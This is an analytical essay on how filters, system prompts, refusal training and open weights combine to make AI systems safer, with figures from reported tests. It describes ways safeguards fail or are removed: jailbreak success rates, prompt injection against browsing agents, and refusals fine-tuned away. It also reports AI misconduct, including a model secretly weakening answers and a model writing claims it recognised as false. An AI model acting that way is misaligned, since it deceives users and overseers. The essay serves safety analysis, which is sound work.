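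Many models also handled these languages badly. An AI judge scored Llama 3.1 8B 76 out of 100 for safety in English and 32 in the African languages. A deployer that runs this model behind Llama Guard in Hausa may therefore have two weak layers. Azime and colleagues didn't measure how often both fail on the same prompt, and some of the low-scoring answers were too garbled to help anyone do harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 97 in the African languages and 99 in English, so a deployer can avoid much of the problem by choosing a stronger model. A filter with 270 million parameters, trained on data made for these languages, was also competitive with much larger ones.

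An Anthropic method suggests that a second layer can add something even when it uses the same model as the first, though this seems like the surest way to duplicate the model's blind spots. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses that asks it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. Apparently a model can notice things when asked about them directly that it did not act on while answering.

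However, the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which makes its own mistakes, and the flagged conversations can include ones in which Claude had already refused. The figure is therefore not an estimate of *c*. The assessment also comes after the response, so it works as monitoring rather than as a filter.

A second layer may also miss things because it lacks the information it needs. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built a system for small language models in which an output filter could compare each answer with its source documents. When they withheld the documents from the same filter, the accuracy of its decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. A hospital that wants an output filter to catch wrong doses would similarly have to give it the patient's weight.

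### A proof about perfect filters

Better engineering can repair some of these failures. But *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves that for some rules, a perfect filter is impossible to build.

In the proof, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs. A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can determine, for any text, whether the policy forbids it. A guard is a program that eventually either blocks or passes any output it is given, and a perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. By the theorem, if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect guard exists for it if and only if the policy is decidable.

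A guard for a decidable policy can run the algorithm that decides it. Conversely, someone with a perfect guard can use it to decide whether any given text is forbidden. They can search through the model's prompts and random choices until they find a combination that produces the text, then check the guard's verdict. The search must end because the model can produce any text. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy can't have a perfect guard.

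Any guard for an undecidable policy therefore makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and have a perfect guard, which is impossible.

An automated guard can always check text against a list of banned phrases, but it can't always determine whether a program would ever do something harmful. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and deletes a hospital's records if the calculation finishes. To classify the program, the guard has to determine whether the calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

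The theorem doesn't determine how often a filter will be wrong in use, because the infinitely many mistakes could all be on texts that nobody will ever see. Amer and colleagues make this precise by taking, for any policy, a finite set of outputs that covers all but a millionth of what the model produces. A guard could pass the permitted outputs in that set and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and would block a permitted one less than once in a million times. This doesn't give a general method for building guards, since no single algorithm can build one for every set and every undecidable policy. But because such guards exist, the theorem sets no upper limit below 100% on *c* and no lower limit above zero on the rate of wrongful blocks.

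Real models stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs and a perfect guard exists in principle. It could be an extremely long list with a verdict for each output.

A low average error rate is less reassuring when attackers choose the requests. Amer and colleagues give α × σ × λ as a lower bound on the expected loss per use, where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss such an output causes. In the invented example, α is one in 1,000 and σ is 4% for the relaxed model behind a working filter. Attackers who can rephrase and try again will push σ up, even if the filter still performs excellently on ordinary traffic.

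The proof is more encouraging for agents, because a monitor that can see and stop every action before it happens can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions. A hospital system could block every order above a set dose, for example, but no such check can determine whether a paragraph of advice will lead somebody to take an overdose. Amer and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the rule that a system must "never" produce something harmful with a tolerated error rate for a stated use and kind of attacker.

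A language model that judges its own answers has the same limit as any other safeguard, so none of this is a reason to move screening from the filter to the model.

### What Fable 5's false alarms cost

It is hard to put real numbers into the example, as Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 behind unusually broad filters shows. Anthropic said at launch that the filters were triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct alarms as well as false ones, and a session can contain many requests, so it isn't comparable with the invented filter's 1%. It does imply that under 5% of sessions included a false alarm.

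Some users also set off the filters much more often than the average. Someone drafting letters may never have noticed them, while a biology teacher would have run into them constantly. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that a writer for the newsletter set off the filter by asking "What is protein?" Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

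Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that a filter blocks to be surer of catching harmful ones, and says it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The alternative was to withhold the model from every user for weeks or months while the filters improved. Releasing it with a crude filter gave users earlier access, a benefit that a count of wrongful blocks leaves out.

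On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote the rules used to train the filter so that they described harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology questions were switched to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, about 85% less often in testing. This should happen far less to people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so researchers in those fields may not get Fable's help.

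Anthropic's later post, *Made with Fable 5.1*, gives the same 85%, but only for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither post gives the share of harmful requests that the old and new filters miss. The company did check that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. The burden on users has clearly fallen, but outsiders can't tell whether *c* fell too.

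According to the same announcement, cybersecurity filters should intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. That part would occur even if the filters were no better at telling attackers from defenders.

Anthropic also published coding results that suggest safeguards can make a model less useful to heavy users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. They are the same model with different safeguards. When a cybersecurity task triggered a filter, the older Opus 4.8 finished the work. Chance may account for part of the five-point gap, but Anthropic says the filters probably lowered Fable's results.

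Under one of the original restrictions, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user, as Fortune (2026) reported the day after the launch. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Without a notice, a user may act on the weaker answer instead of trying another product. The practice could also make people doubt answers that hadn't been weakened. Anthropic ended it within two days.

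Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside tester's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. These results are for the model and its filters together, so a developer can't tell from them how much of the protection would remain if the model became less cautious.

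### Getting more help from a cautious model

The invented example includes only a strict model and a relaxed one, so every gain in helpfulness means some loss of safety. Better training can weaken that trade-off. In 2025 OpenAI introduced *safe-completions*, a method that rewards a model for giving as much help as its safety rules allow, instead of teaching it to choose between complying and refusing.

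*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the older method's weakness with a request for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious. The model had learned to judge a request by its apparent intention, which a user can disguise by rewording the request.

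Safe-completion training scores the answer instead. Each response gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between zero and one, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the rules gets zero reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward. A response that explains the general principles, leaves out the dangerous specifics and suggests a legitimate way forward can score well on both. For example, under the revised rules the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a procedure to follow.

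Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. In a separate comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the researchers think the extra failures were probably less severe.

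The method also made failures milder, which the formula doesn't capture because it treats all harmful answers as equally severe. Among the unsafe responses to 620 biology prompts, the researchers rated 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. These two released models differ in many other ways, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

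Safe-completion training produces something close to stand-alone behaviour, because it makes the answer acceptable without assuming a filter. It also provides some of the helpfulness that people hope to gain by letting a model rely on filters. But Yuan and colleagues didn't compare their model with a more permissive model behind a filter, so a developer with a very good filter might still gain by making its model more permissive.

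The method may also interact badly with the filters that Feng and colleagues tested. GPT-5's approved reply to the firework request apologises and declines, then offers safer help. If a reply like this included too much detail, a filter that treats apologies as a sign of safety would be more likely to pass it. Developers that change how a model declines should therefore retest the filter.

### When each layer leans on the other

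The more one layer catches, the less another seems worth adding. In the invented example, adding the filter to the relaxed model prevents 360 harmful answers, with about 28 wrongful blocks for each one prevented. Adding the same filter to the strict model prevents only 90, with about 109 wrongful blocks for each.

Suppose a company considers one harmful answer as bad as 100 wrongful blocks, and is running the strict model with the filter. The filter's team calculates that the filter makes 109 wrongful blocks for each harmful answer it prevents, so it decides to switch the filter off. The model's team calculates that relaxing the model would be a large improvement with a filter in place. Either change alone would help. If both teams go ahead, the company will have a relaxed model with no filter and deliver 400 harmful answers, which is the worst of the four combinations by its own standard.

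Two teams in one company can prevent this by talking to each other. Prevention is harder when a developer and a deployer each pay for their own layer and someone else suffers the harm. The deployer would like a stricter model so that it can spend less on filters, and the developer would like deployers to run filters so that its model can refuse less. Economists call this free riding, because each party hopes to benefit from protection that another pays for.

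The effects of free riding depend on how the efforts combine, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). On an island where each resident maintains a stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. In other cases only the best effort counts, as when several defenders fire at an incoming missile and one hit is enough. Hal Varian applied this to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). He found that when reliability depends on the best effort or the total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work and the others free ride.

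A model and its filter are more like the missile defenders, since either can stop a harmful answer, which makes it tempting to rely on whichever is better at it. Competing deployers are more like the islanders, because someone turned away by one product can look for the one with the weakest protection. A careful deployer still protects its own users, but it may do little to stop a determined attacker from getting an answer elsewhere.

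The political scientist Scott Sagan described similar problems with guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Extra guards can share a common failure, or neglect their duties because they expect someone else to act. Managers may also take more risks because they feel better protected. A developer can produce the same result as a guard's neglect by training its model to leave certain requests to the filter, though the model isn't neglecting its duties in the same sense. A developer that releases a more dangerous model because its filters are good also uses up some of the added protection, which may be reasonable if it has accounted for that loss.

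One defence is to set a target for each layer and test it with the other switched off. A limit of 200 harmful answers per million requests would rule out the relaxed model, which delivers 400 on its own. But the relaxed model with the filter always running is the best combination for a company that considers one harmful answer as bad as 100 wrongful blocks. With the limit in place, that company would have to accept about 17,800 extra wrongful blocks per million requests to be protected if the filter is missing. The protection is well worth that many blocks for answers about pathogens, but not for crude jokes.

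## How models behave when prompts and filters are removed

A tester can measure how much a layer contributes by running the same test with and without it. A few developers have published both results, which provide real figures for some of the invented numbers in the last section. Each comparison removes the system prompt, the filter or the model's refusal training.

If a model becomes much less safe when a prompt or filter is removed, that safeguard was preventing much of the unsafe behavior, but the developer may never have intended the model to rely on it. A small drop in safety is reassuring only if the test was hard enough for the model to fail.

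### No system prompt

In September 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 through the API with no system prompt, and again with a near-final version of the prompt for its Claude apps. Both tests used the same weights and requests, with the production filters off. Single requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. In the longer conversations, another Claude model played a user following a script by Anthropic's policy experts, and Fable 5.1 passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout.

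| Test of Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | Claude app's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests handled harmlessly | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Risky single requests about disordered eating handled harmlessly | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Conversations about suicide and self-harm handled appropriately | 60% | 94% |
| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately | 84% | 100% |
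| Election conversations handled appropriately | 90% | 88% |

On the harmful single requests, the prompt cut Fable 5.1's share of harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47%. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 without a prompt, but with it was practically level with Fable 5, which had the best score. Someone who tested only the Claude app would not have noticed that the newer model did worse than Fable 5 when the prompt was removed.

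Much of that weakness concerned illegal drugs. When a user presented a question as harm reduction, the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades these answers strictly and notes that many discouraged drug use, so some of the 5.33% would probably look acceptable to a drugs worker.

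The prompt also made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often. In the last section's hypothetical service, which receives 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 legitimate ones, these rates would mean about 49 fewer harmful answers and 3,400 more wrongful refusals, or about 70 wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented. This overstates the number of wrongful refusals, because the harmless requests in Anthropic's test all touched on sensitive subjects and most everyday requests don't. The same calculation for Fable 5 gives about 220 wrongful refusals per harmful answer prevented. The prompt helps Fable 5.1 more mainly because that model makes more mistakes without it. For disordered eating, the prompt helped without causing any refusals of harmless requests in the test.

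In tests on self-harm, the prompt's measured effect depended on the length of the conversation. On single messages that might indicate a risk, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 99.30% of the time without a prompt and 100% with one. In long conversations, the prompt raised the pass rate by 34 percentage points, an effect that a developer testing only single messages would miss. The margins of error were 14 points without the prompt and 7 with it, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain all of it.

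The deployer of the teenagers' app starts with a model that handled 60% of these conversations appropriately. Anthropic encourages deployers to add safeguards comparable to its own. But Anthropic tested the model only with its whole prompt or without it, so a deployer can't tell from the scores which instructions made the difference.

A prompt doesn't improve every result. The small drop in the election test was within the margin of error. But in Anthropic's June tests, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, handled 92% of child-safety conversations appropriately without the prompt and 85% with it. The margins of error barely touch, so this drop may be real.

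People who favour outside safeguards can point out that Anthropic improved its product before launch without retraining the model. But three months later, the model alone still did not clearly perform as well. In June Anthropic said that training the model to handle drug questions better was a priority, yet in September those questions were the main reason that Fable 5.1 scored below Opus 5 without a prompt. On self-harm conversations, Fable 5 scored 58% without a prompt and its successor scored 60%. The newer model did improve in some ways, for example by suggesting fewer substitutes for self-harm such as holding ice, a method whose value clinicians dispute. The scores don't show whether a good prompt made retraining seem less urgent or three months was too short for a difficult problem.

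### A worse system prompt

Someone can also replace a prompt with a bad one. Anthropic used the MASK benchmark to test whether its models would contradict their stated beliefs under pressure from a user or a system prompt. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, was less honest on this test than Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt steered it towards false claims, it wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning, it identified these claims as false but treated the request as "low-harm".

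A model that follows the third position should adapt to its setting when little is at stake, so it may reasonably write such things for a deployer running a game or a parody. However, it risks misjudging the stakes.

Changes to its prompt have altered how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, behaves in public. In May 2025, the Grok bot on the social network X repeatedly brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation to direct its response on a political topic. In July, the bot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds the bot, which had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. These included instructions to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The company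 said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

If xAI's account is right, the same weights behaved acceptably under one set of instructions and terribly under another. This supports the case for models behaving as if they stand alone, because a model with firmer training should have refused to praise Hitler whatever tone the prompt asked for. But the incidents are much weaker evidence than a controlled test, because the posts Grok was answering also changed from day to day and the public mostly saw the worst replies.

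Grok's image tools failed in a different way. Users made sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, and in January 2026 X said it had added technical measures to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Narayanan and Kapoor had thought a similar restriction worthwhile, but X added this one only after the harm had begun.

### No filter

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, has reported one of the clearest comparisons of a model with and without a filter. In January 2025 it released R1, which reasons at length before answering. The company's own chat service runs R1 with what it calls a risk control system, which people who download the model don't get.

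The system described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If a word matches, the system sends the question and R1's answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with 11 safety standards to apply. It withdraws the exchange if V3 finds a violation. The standards cover harmful medical advice, but V3 reviews an answer that gives a wrong paracetamol dose only if the question contains a word on the list.

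DeepSeek wrote 560 risky questions in Chinese and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. It ran R1 and V3 on these questions with and without the risk control system. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response as unsafe, safe or a rejection, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample. DeepSeek then repeated the test with the questions combined with a collection of 2,232 ready-made jailbreak texts.

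| Model and test | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, with filter | Rejected, no filter | Rejected, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, plain questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| V3, plain questions | 17.6% | 5.3% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| R1, jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 87.3% |
| V3, jailbreaks | 36.4% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 46.5% |

These results give real estimates of *c*, the share of a model's misses that a filter catches. On the plain questions the filter stopped 66% of R1's unsafe answers and 70% of V3's, well below the 90% in the invented example. It did best on illegal activity, where it stopped 77% of R1's unsafe answers, and worst on discrimination, at 54%. A list of keywords probably catches answers about drugs and weapons more reliably than prejudiced remarks in ordinary words.

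The filter stopped about 95% of the unsafe answers to the jailbreaks. A text that persuades one model to cooperate doesn't necessarily persuade another that only has to judge the result, so the filter can work even where layers with the same blind spots would be expected to fail together. V3 must also watch for manipulation under the first of its 11 standards. It caught most of its own unsafe answers when reviewing them, much as Claude could flag conversations in Anthropic's self-assessment experiment.

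The filter also removed some safe answers. On the plain questions, R1's rejections rose by 21.7 percentage points, while its unsafe answers fell by 16.7 and its safe ones by 5. Roughly three in four of the extra rejections replaced unsafe answers. All the questions in this test were risky, so it doesn't measure how often the filter blocks answers for ordinary users.

R1 and V3 give unsafe responses to 4.3% and 2.3% of jailbreak prompts with the filter on, but their rates differ by almost 50 percentage points without it. If the filter were missing from one request in ten, R1's overall rate would rise to about 12.5% and V3's to about 5.7%. A deployer who chose between them using the filtered scores would miss most of the difference, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the unfiltered model.

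### Why was R1's gap so large?

The gap between R1's safety with and without the filter measures how much the service depended on the filter, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek deliberately left R1's safety to it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, offers the simpler explanation that R1 "has not undergone extensive safety training". The study also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and suggests that training a model to reason may have affected its safety. DeepSeek could have tried to make R1 safer by itself and failed.

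Even so, DeepSeek's advice matches the first position. *DeepSeek-R1* recommends that anyone offering a service based on R1 add a similar risk control system, with standards suited to their own needs. The figures are a good reason to follow that advice, and also to want safer weights, since DeepSeek can't make anyone follow it.

The gap between a model's scores with and without a filter also depends on what the test counts as harm. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1's safety score fell from 89.3% with the filter to 35.0% without it. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor result mainly to its handling of intellectual property, such as its willingness to supply the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Supplying song lyrics is a problem, but a far less serious one than readers might expect from a safety score of 35%.

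DeepSeek's summary of six public benchmarks can understate the filter's effect. R1's average falls only from 95.0% to 85.9% without the filter, but HarmBench is the only one of the six with a separate unfiltered score, so the average doesn't measure how the filter affects the other five.

Part of R1's low score came from its visible reasoning. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and judged only the final answer, the unfiltered score rose from 35.0% to 58.0%. Anthropic saw a milder version of this problem in Mythos 5, whose reasoning summaries sometimes contained sensitive material that the final answers correctly left out. A deployer who shows users the model's reasoning needs to filter the reasoning too.

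### The same filter on different models

Anthropic also tested prompt injection with and without its existing safeguards, keeping the model weights and the attacks the same. It built 129 test environments for models that use a web browser and tried each attack ten times.

| Model, reasoning switched on | Successful attacks, no safeguards | Successful attacks, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% |
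| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 24.7% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were about equally vulnerable without safeguards, but equivalent safeguards stopped 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Mythos 5 and 98% of those on Opus 4.8. So a developer can't measure *c* for a filter on one model and assume it will be the same on the next. Mythos Preview did slightly better without any safeguards than Mythos 5 did with them, which is the best result in these tests for people who want models to be robust on their own.

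Anthropic then wrote new safeguards in response to these results, and every attack on Mythos 5 failed. People who favour outside protection can reasonably count this as a success, but some attacks may succeed once attackers adapt to the new safeguards.

In a similar test on coding tasks, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts without safeguards and 0.41% with them. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11 out of 40 when safeguards were added, but Anthropic found that chance could easily explain the rise. Too few attacks succeeded for the test to show whether the safeguards were working.

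### A filter that the test doesn't reach

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different filters, so their launch seemed to allow another direct comparison. On Anthropic's general test of harmful requests, with no system prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. Taken alone, this result would suggest that Fable 5's extra filters didn't help.

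But the filters target a few subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology, while the test covered 16 policy areas. The results were very different on offensive cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic had a helpful-only model act as the attacker, which could take up to 400 turns and go back whenever a filter blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic had chosen tasks that weaker models could usually do, so lack of skill doesn't explain the 5%. Still, the two systems differ in both model and filters, and there is no published figure for Mythos 5 on the same tasks, so outsiders can't tell how many of the attacks Fable 5 would have refused without its filters.

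Filters can lower a model's scores on benchmarks of ability by interfering with questions that have nothing to do with misuse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing that triggered its safeguards. Such figures go out of date quickly as Anthropic revises its filters.

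On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. This difference may not be due to the safeguards, because the two groups contained different tasks and the diverted ones may have been harder. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, far more than the 5% of ordinary sessions in which Anthropic expected them to act.

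Testers can avoid some of this confusion by labelling what they tested. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, grades bare models and complete systems separately in its AILuminate safety benchmark. A hospital buying a finished tool should look at the system grade, while a company planning to download weights should look at the bare-model grade. The difference between the two grades measures the effect of the safeguards only if both grades are for the same model. Anthropic could publish such pairs of grades for its current models, since its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two sets of safeguards.

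### When a filter brings in another model

When a filter reroutes a conversation to another model, the user's safety depends on that model. In June, Anthropic ran about 440 automated investigations of each model with its safeguards on, using a helpful-only model to try to draw the model being tested into misuse. Fable 5 seemed less open to misuse overall than Opus 4.8, but more than half of the conversation transcripts involved a fallback to Opus, which means much of the behavior tested was Opus's.

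In September Anthropic repeated the exercise for Fable 5.1 with about 720 investigations. The filter worked as intended, but passing conversations to older models caused small regressions on several measures. Anthropic points out that the older model is also less able to help with anything dangerous, so a somewhat more willing answer may do less harm.

An extra layer may not always make a system safer. If a filter only refuses requests, users go without an answer when it makes a mistake. But if it passes requests to an older model, that model also needs to behave well without other safeguards, because the developer may have given it little attention since releasing its successor.

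### No refusal training

Removing refusal training changes the model's weights, so the comparison can't be as clean as switching off a filter. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 largely carried out the simulated voter-suppression campaign described earlier. In a second scenario, Anthropic told it to find divisions in a society and inflame them with emotional messages, and it met 46.8% of the success criteria. The fully trained model refused both campaigns. Anthropic ran each scenario nine times and scored it against 70 criteria.

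Refusal training stopped these campaigns without a filter, which supports putting at least some limits in the model itself. But the test was easy in one respect, because both tasks were obvious violations. When asked for voter-outreach scripts that seemed to come from local residents, Mythos 5 wrote them despite noting that this could be deceptive. The Claude app's system prompt fixed that problem.

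Refusal training was also less reliable when the model could operate a computer. Without filters, Mythos 5 refused 85.71% of 112 malicious tasks, which included surveillance and spreading harmful content. It sometimes agreed to compile information about individuals. Mythos Preview had refused 93.75% of the same tasks, so the newer model depended somewhat more on any safeguards a deployer adds.

As models become more capable, refusal training has to prevent more harm. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. A model in that tier could run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated targets and may have become too easy. In the same period, the ordinary version was slightly more likely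 than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

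## Open weights: when no outside safeguard can be guaranteed

Anthropic keeps its helpful-only models in-house. A developer that publishes a model's weights has to assume that someone will make a helpful-only version and share it. The developer can't require anyone to run a filter, can't see how people use the model, and can't withdraw it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It points out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training survives. Open models are also harder to fix. Anthropic revised one of Fable 5's filters for everyone within two days, but the publisher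 of an open model can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it.

Publishing a filter alongside the weights still helps. Anyone can switch it off, but it prevents some accidents, deters people with little skill and gives deployers something to build on. Meta's advice to add filters helps for the same reasons, even though Meta can't enforce it.

Further training can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless training data eroded a model's safety behaviour. If a hospital trained a downloaded model on its discharge letters to teach it the house style, the model might become more likely to tell a suicidal person how much paracetamol is toxic. The hospital wouldn't know unless it repeated its safety tests.

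Few people have the skill and equipment to modify a very large model, but a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to run. The largest models need expensive hardware, which keeps some of those users from running them.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying US ones. An attacker may not have to modify K3 to misuse it. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in tests by the British and US governments. On average, K3 completed 17 of the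 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable US models completed 28.5.

In the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), dated 24 July, technology companies urged Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic didn't sign.

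The signatories concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say closed models aren't inherently safe either, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. For example, outsiders couldn't have noticed Anthropic's 11-month gap in filtering its contractors' chats until the company disclosed it. They add that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure. With open weights, many researchers can find a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards, and defenders can use models as capable as the ones attackers have.

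The argument about safeguards is right about who can develop them but less informative about who will use them. A hospital may well install a better filter published by a university, but someone who deliberately removed the old filter won't.

Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days after the letter. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to stop misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate US businesses. But he thought open models may carry a higher risk than closed ones, because developers lose control of them.

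Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing rather than a ban, covering all models above a certain capability, open and closed. Testers would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and action against companies that train models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale.

Unlike the signatories, Amodei thought broad access to capable models was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology. Such a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

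Both sides have money at stake. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed-model business, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield US AI companies from competition. Many signatories sell chips, computing services or products that open models make more valuable.

In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's security concerns credible. But it points out that the models that broke into Hugging Face that July were closed models that OpenAI was testing with reduced refusals. The defenders were using commercial models that restricted the abilities they needed. The firm adds that commercial models regularly refuse security work that a client has authorised in writing, so some testers can only do it reliably with open weights.

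Openness probably helps defenders more in some fields than in others. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can vaccinate a country that fast. Neither side measured the balance between attackers and defenders in either field.

Amodei has the better argument about timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable for a product its maker can recall. With open weights, the harm may not appear until it is too late to withdraw the model. Testing before release doesn't presume that open models are dangerous, and a good result would help their supporters. But the tests would have to cover more than the version the developer plans to publish.

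### Testing the version an attacker could make

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make it dangerous. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted that other developers had estimated misuse by measuring how often the released model refused harmful requests. A determined attacker would modify the model first. The researchers therefore assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

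After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Against this attacker, its refusals were worth very little.

The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. Its hacking scores barely improved and also stayed below o3's.

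OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach that level either. On this reasoning, the release was acceptable because of the model's limited capabilities rather than its refusals, which OpenAI had shown an attacker could remove.

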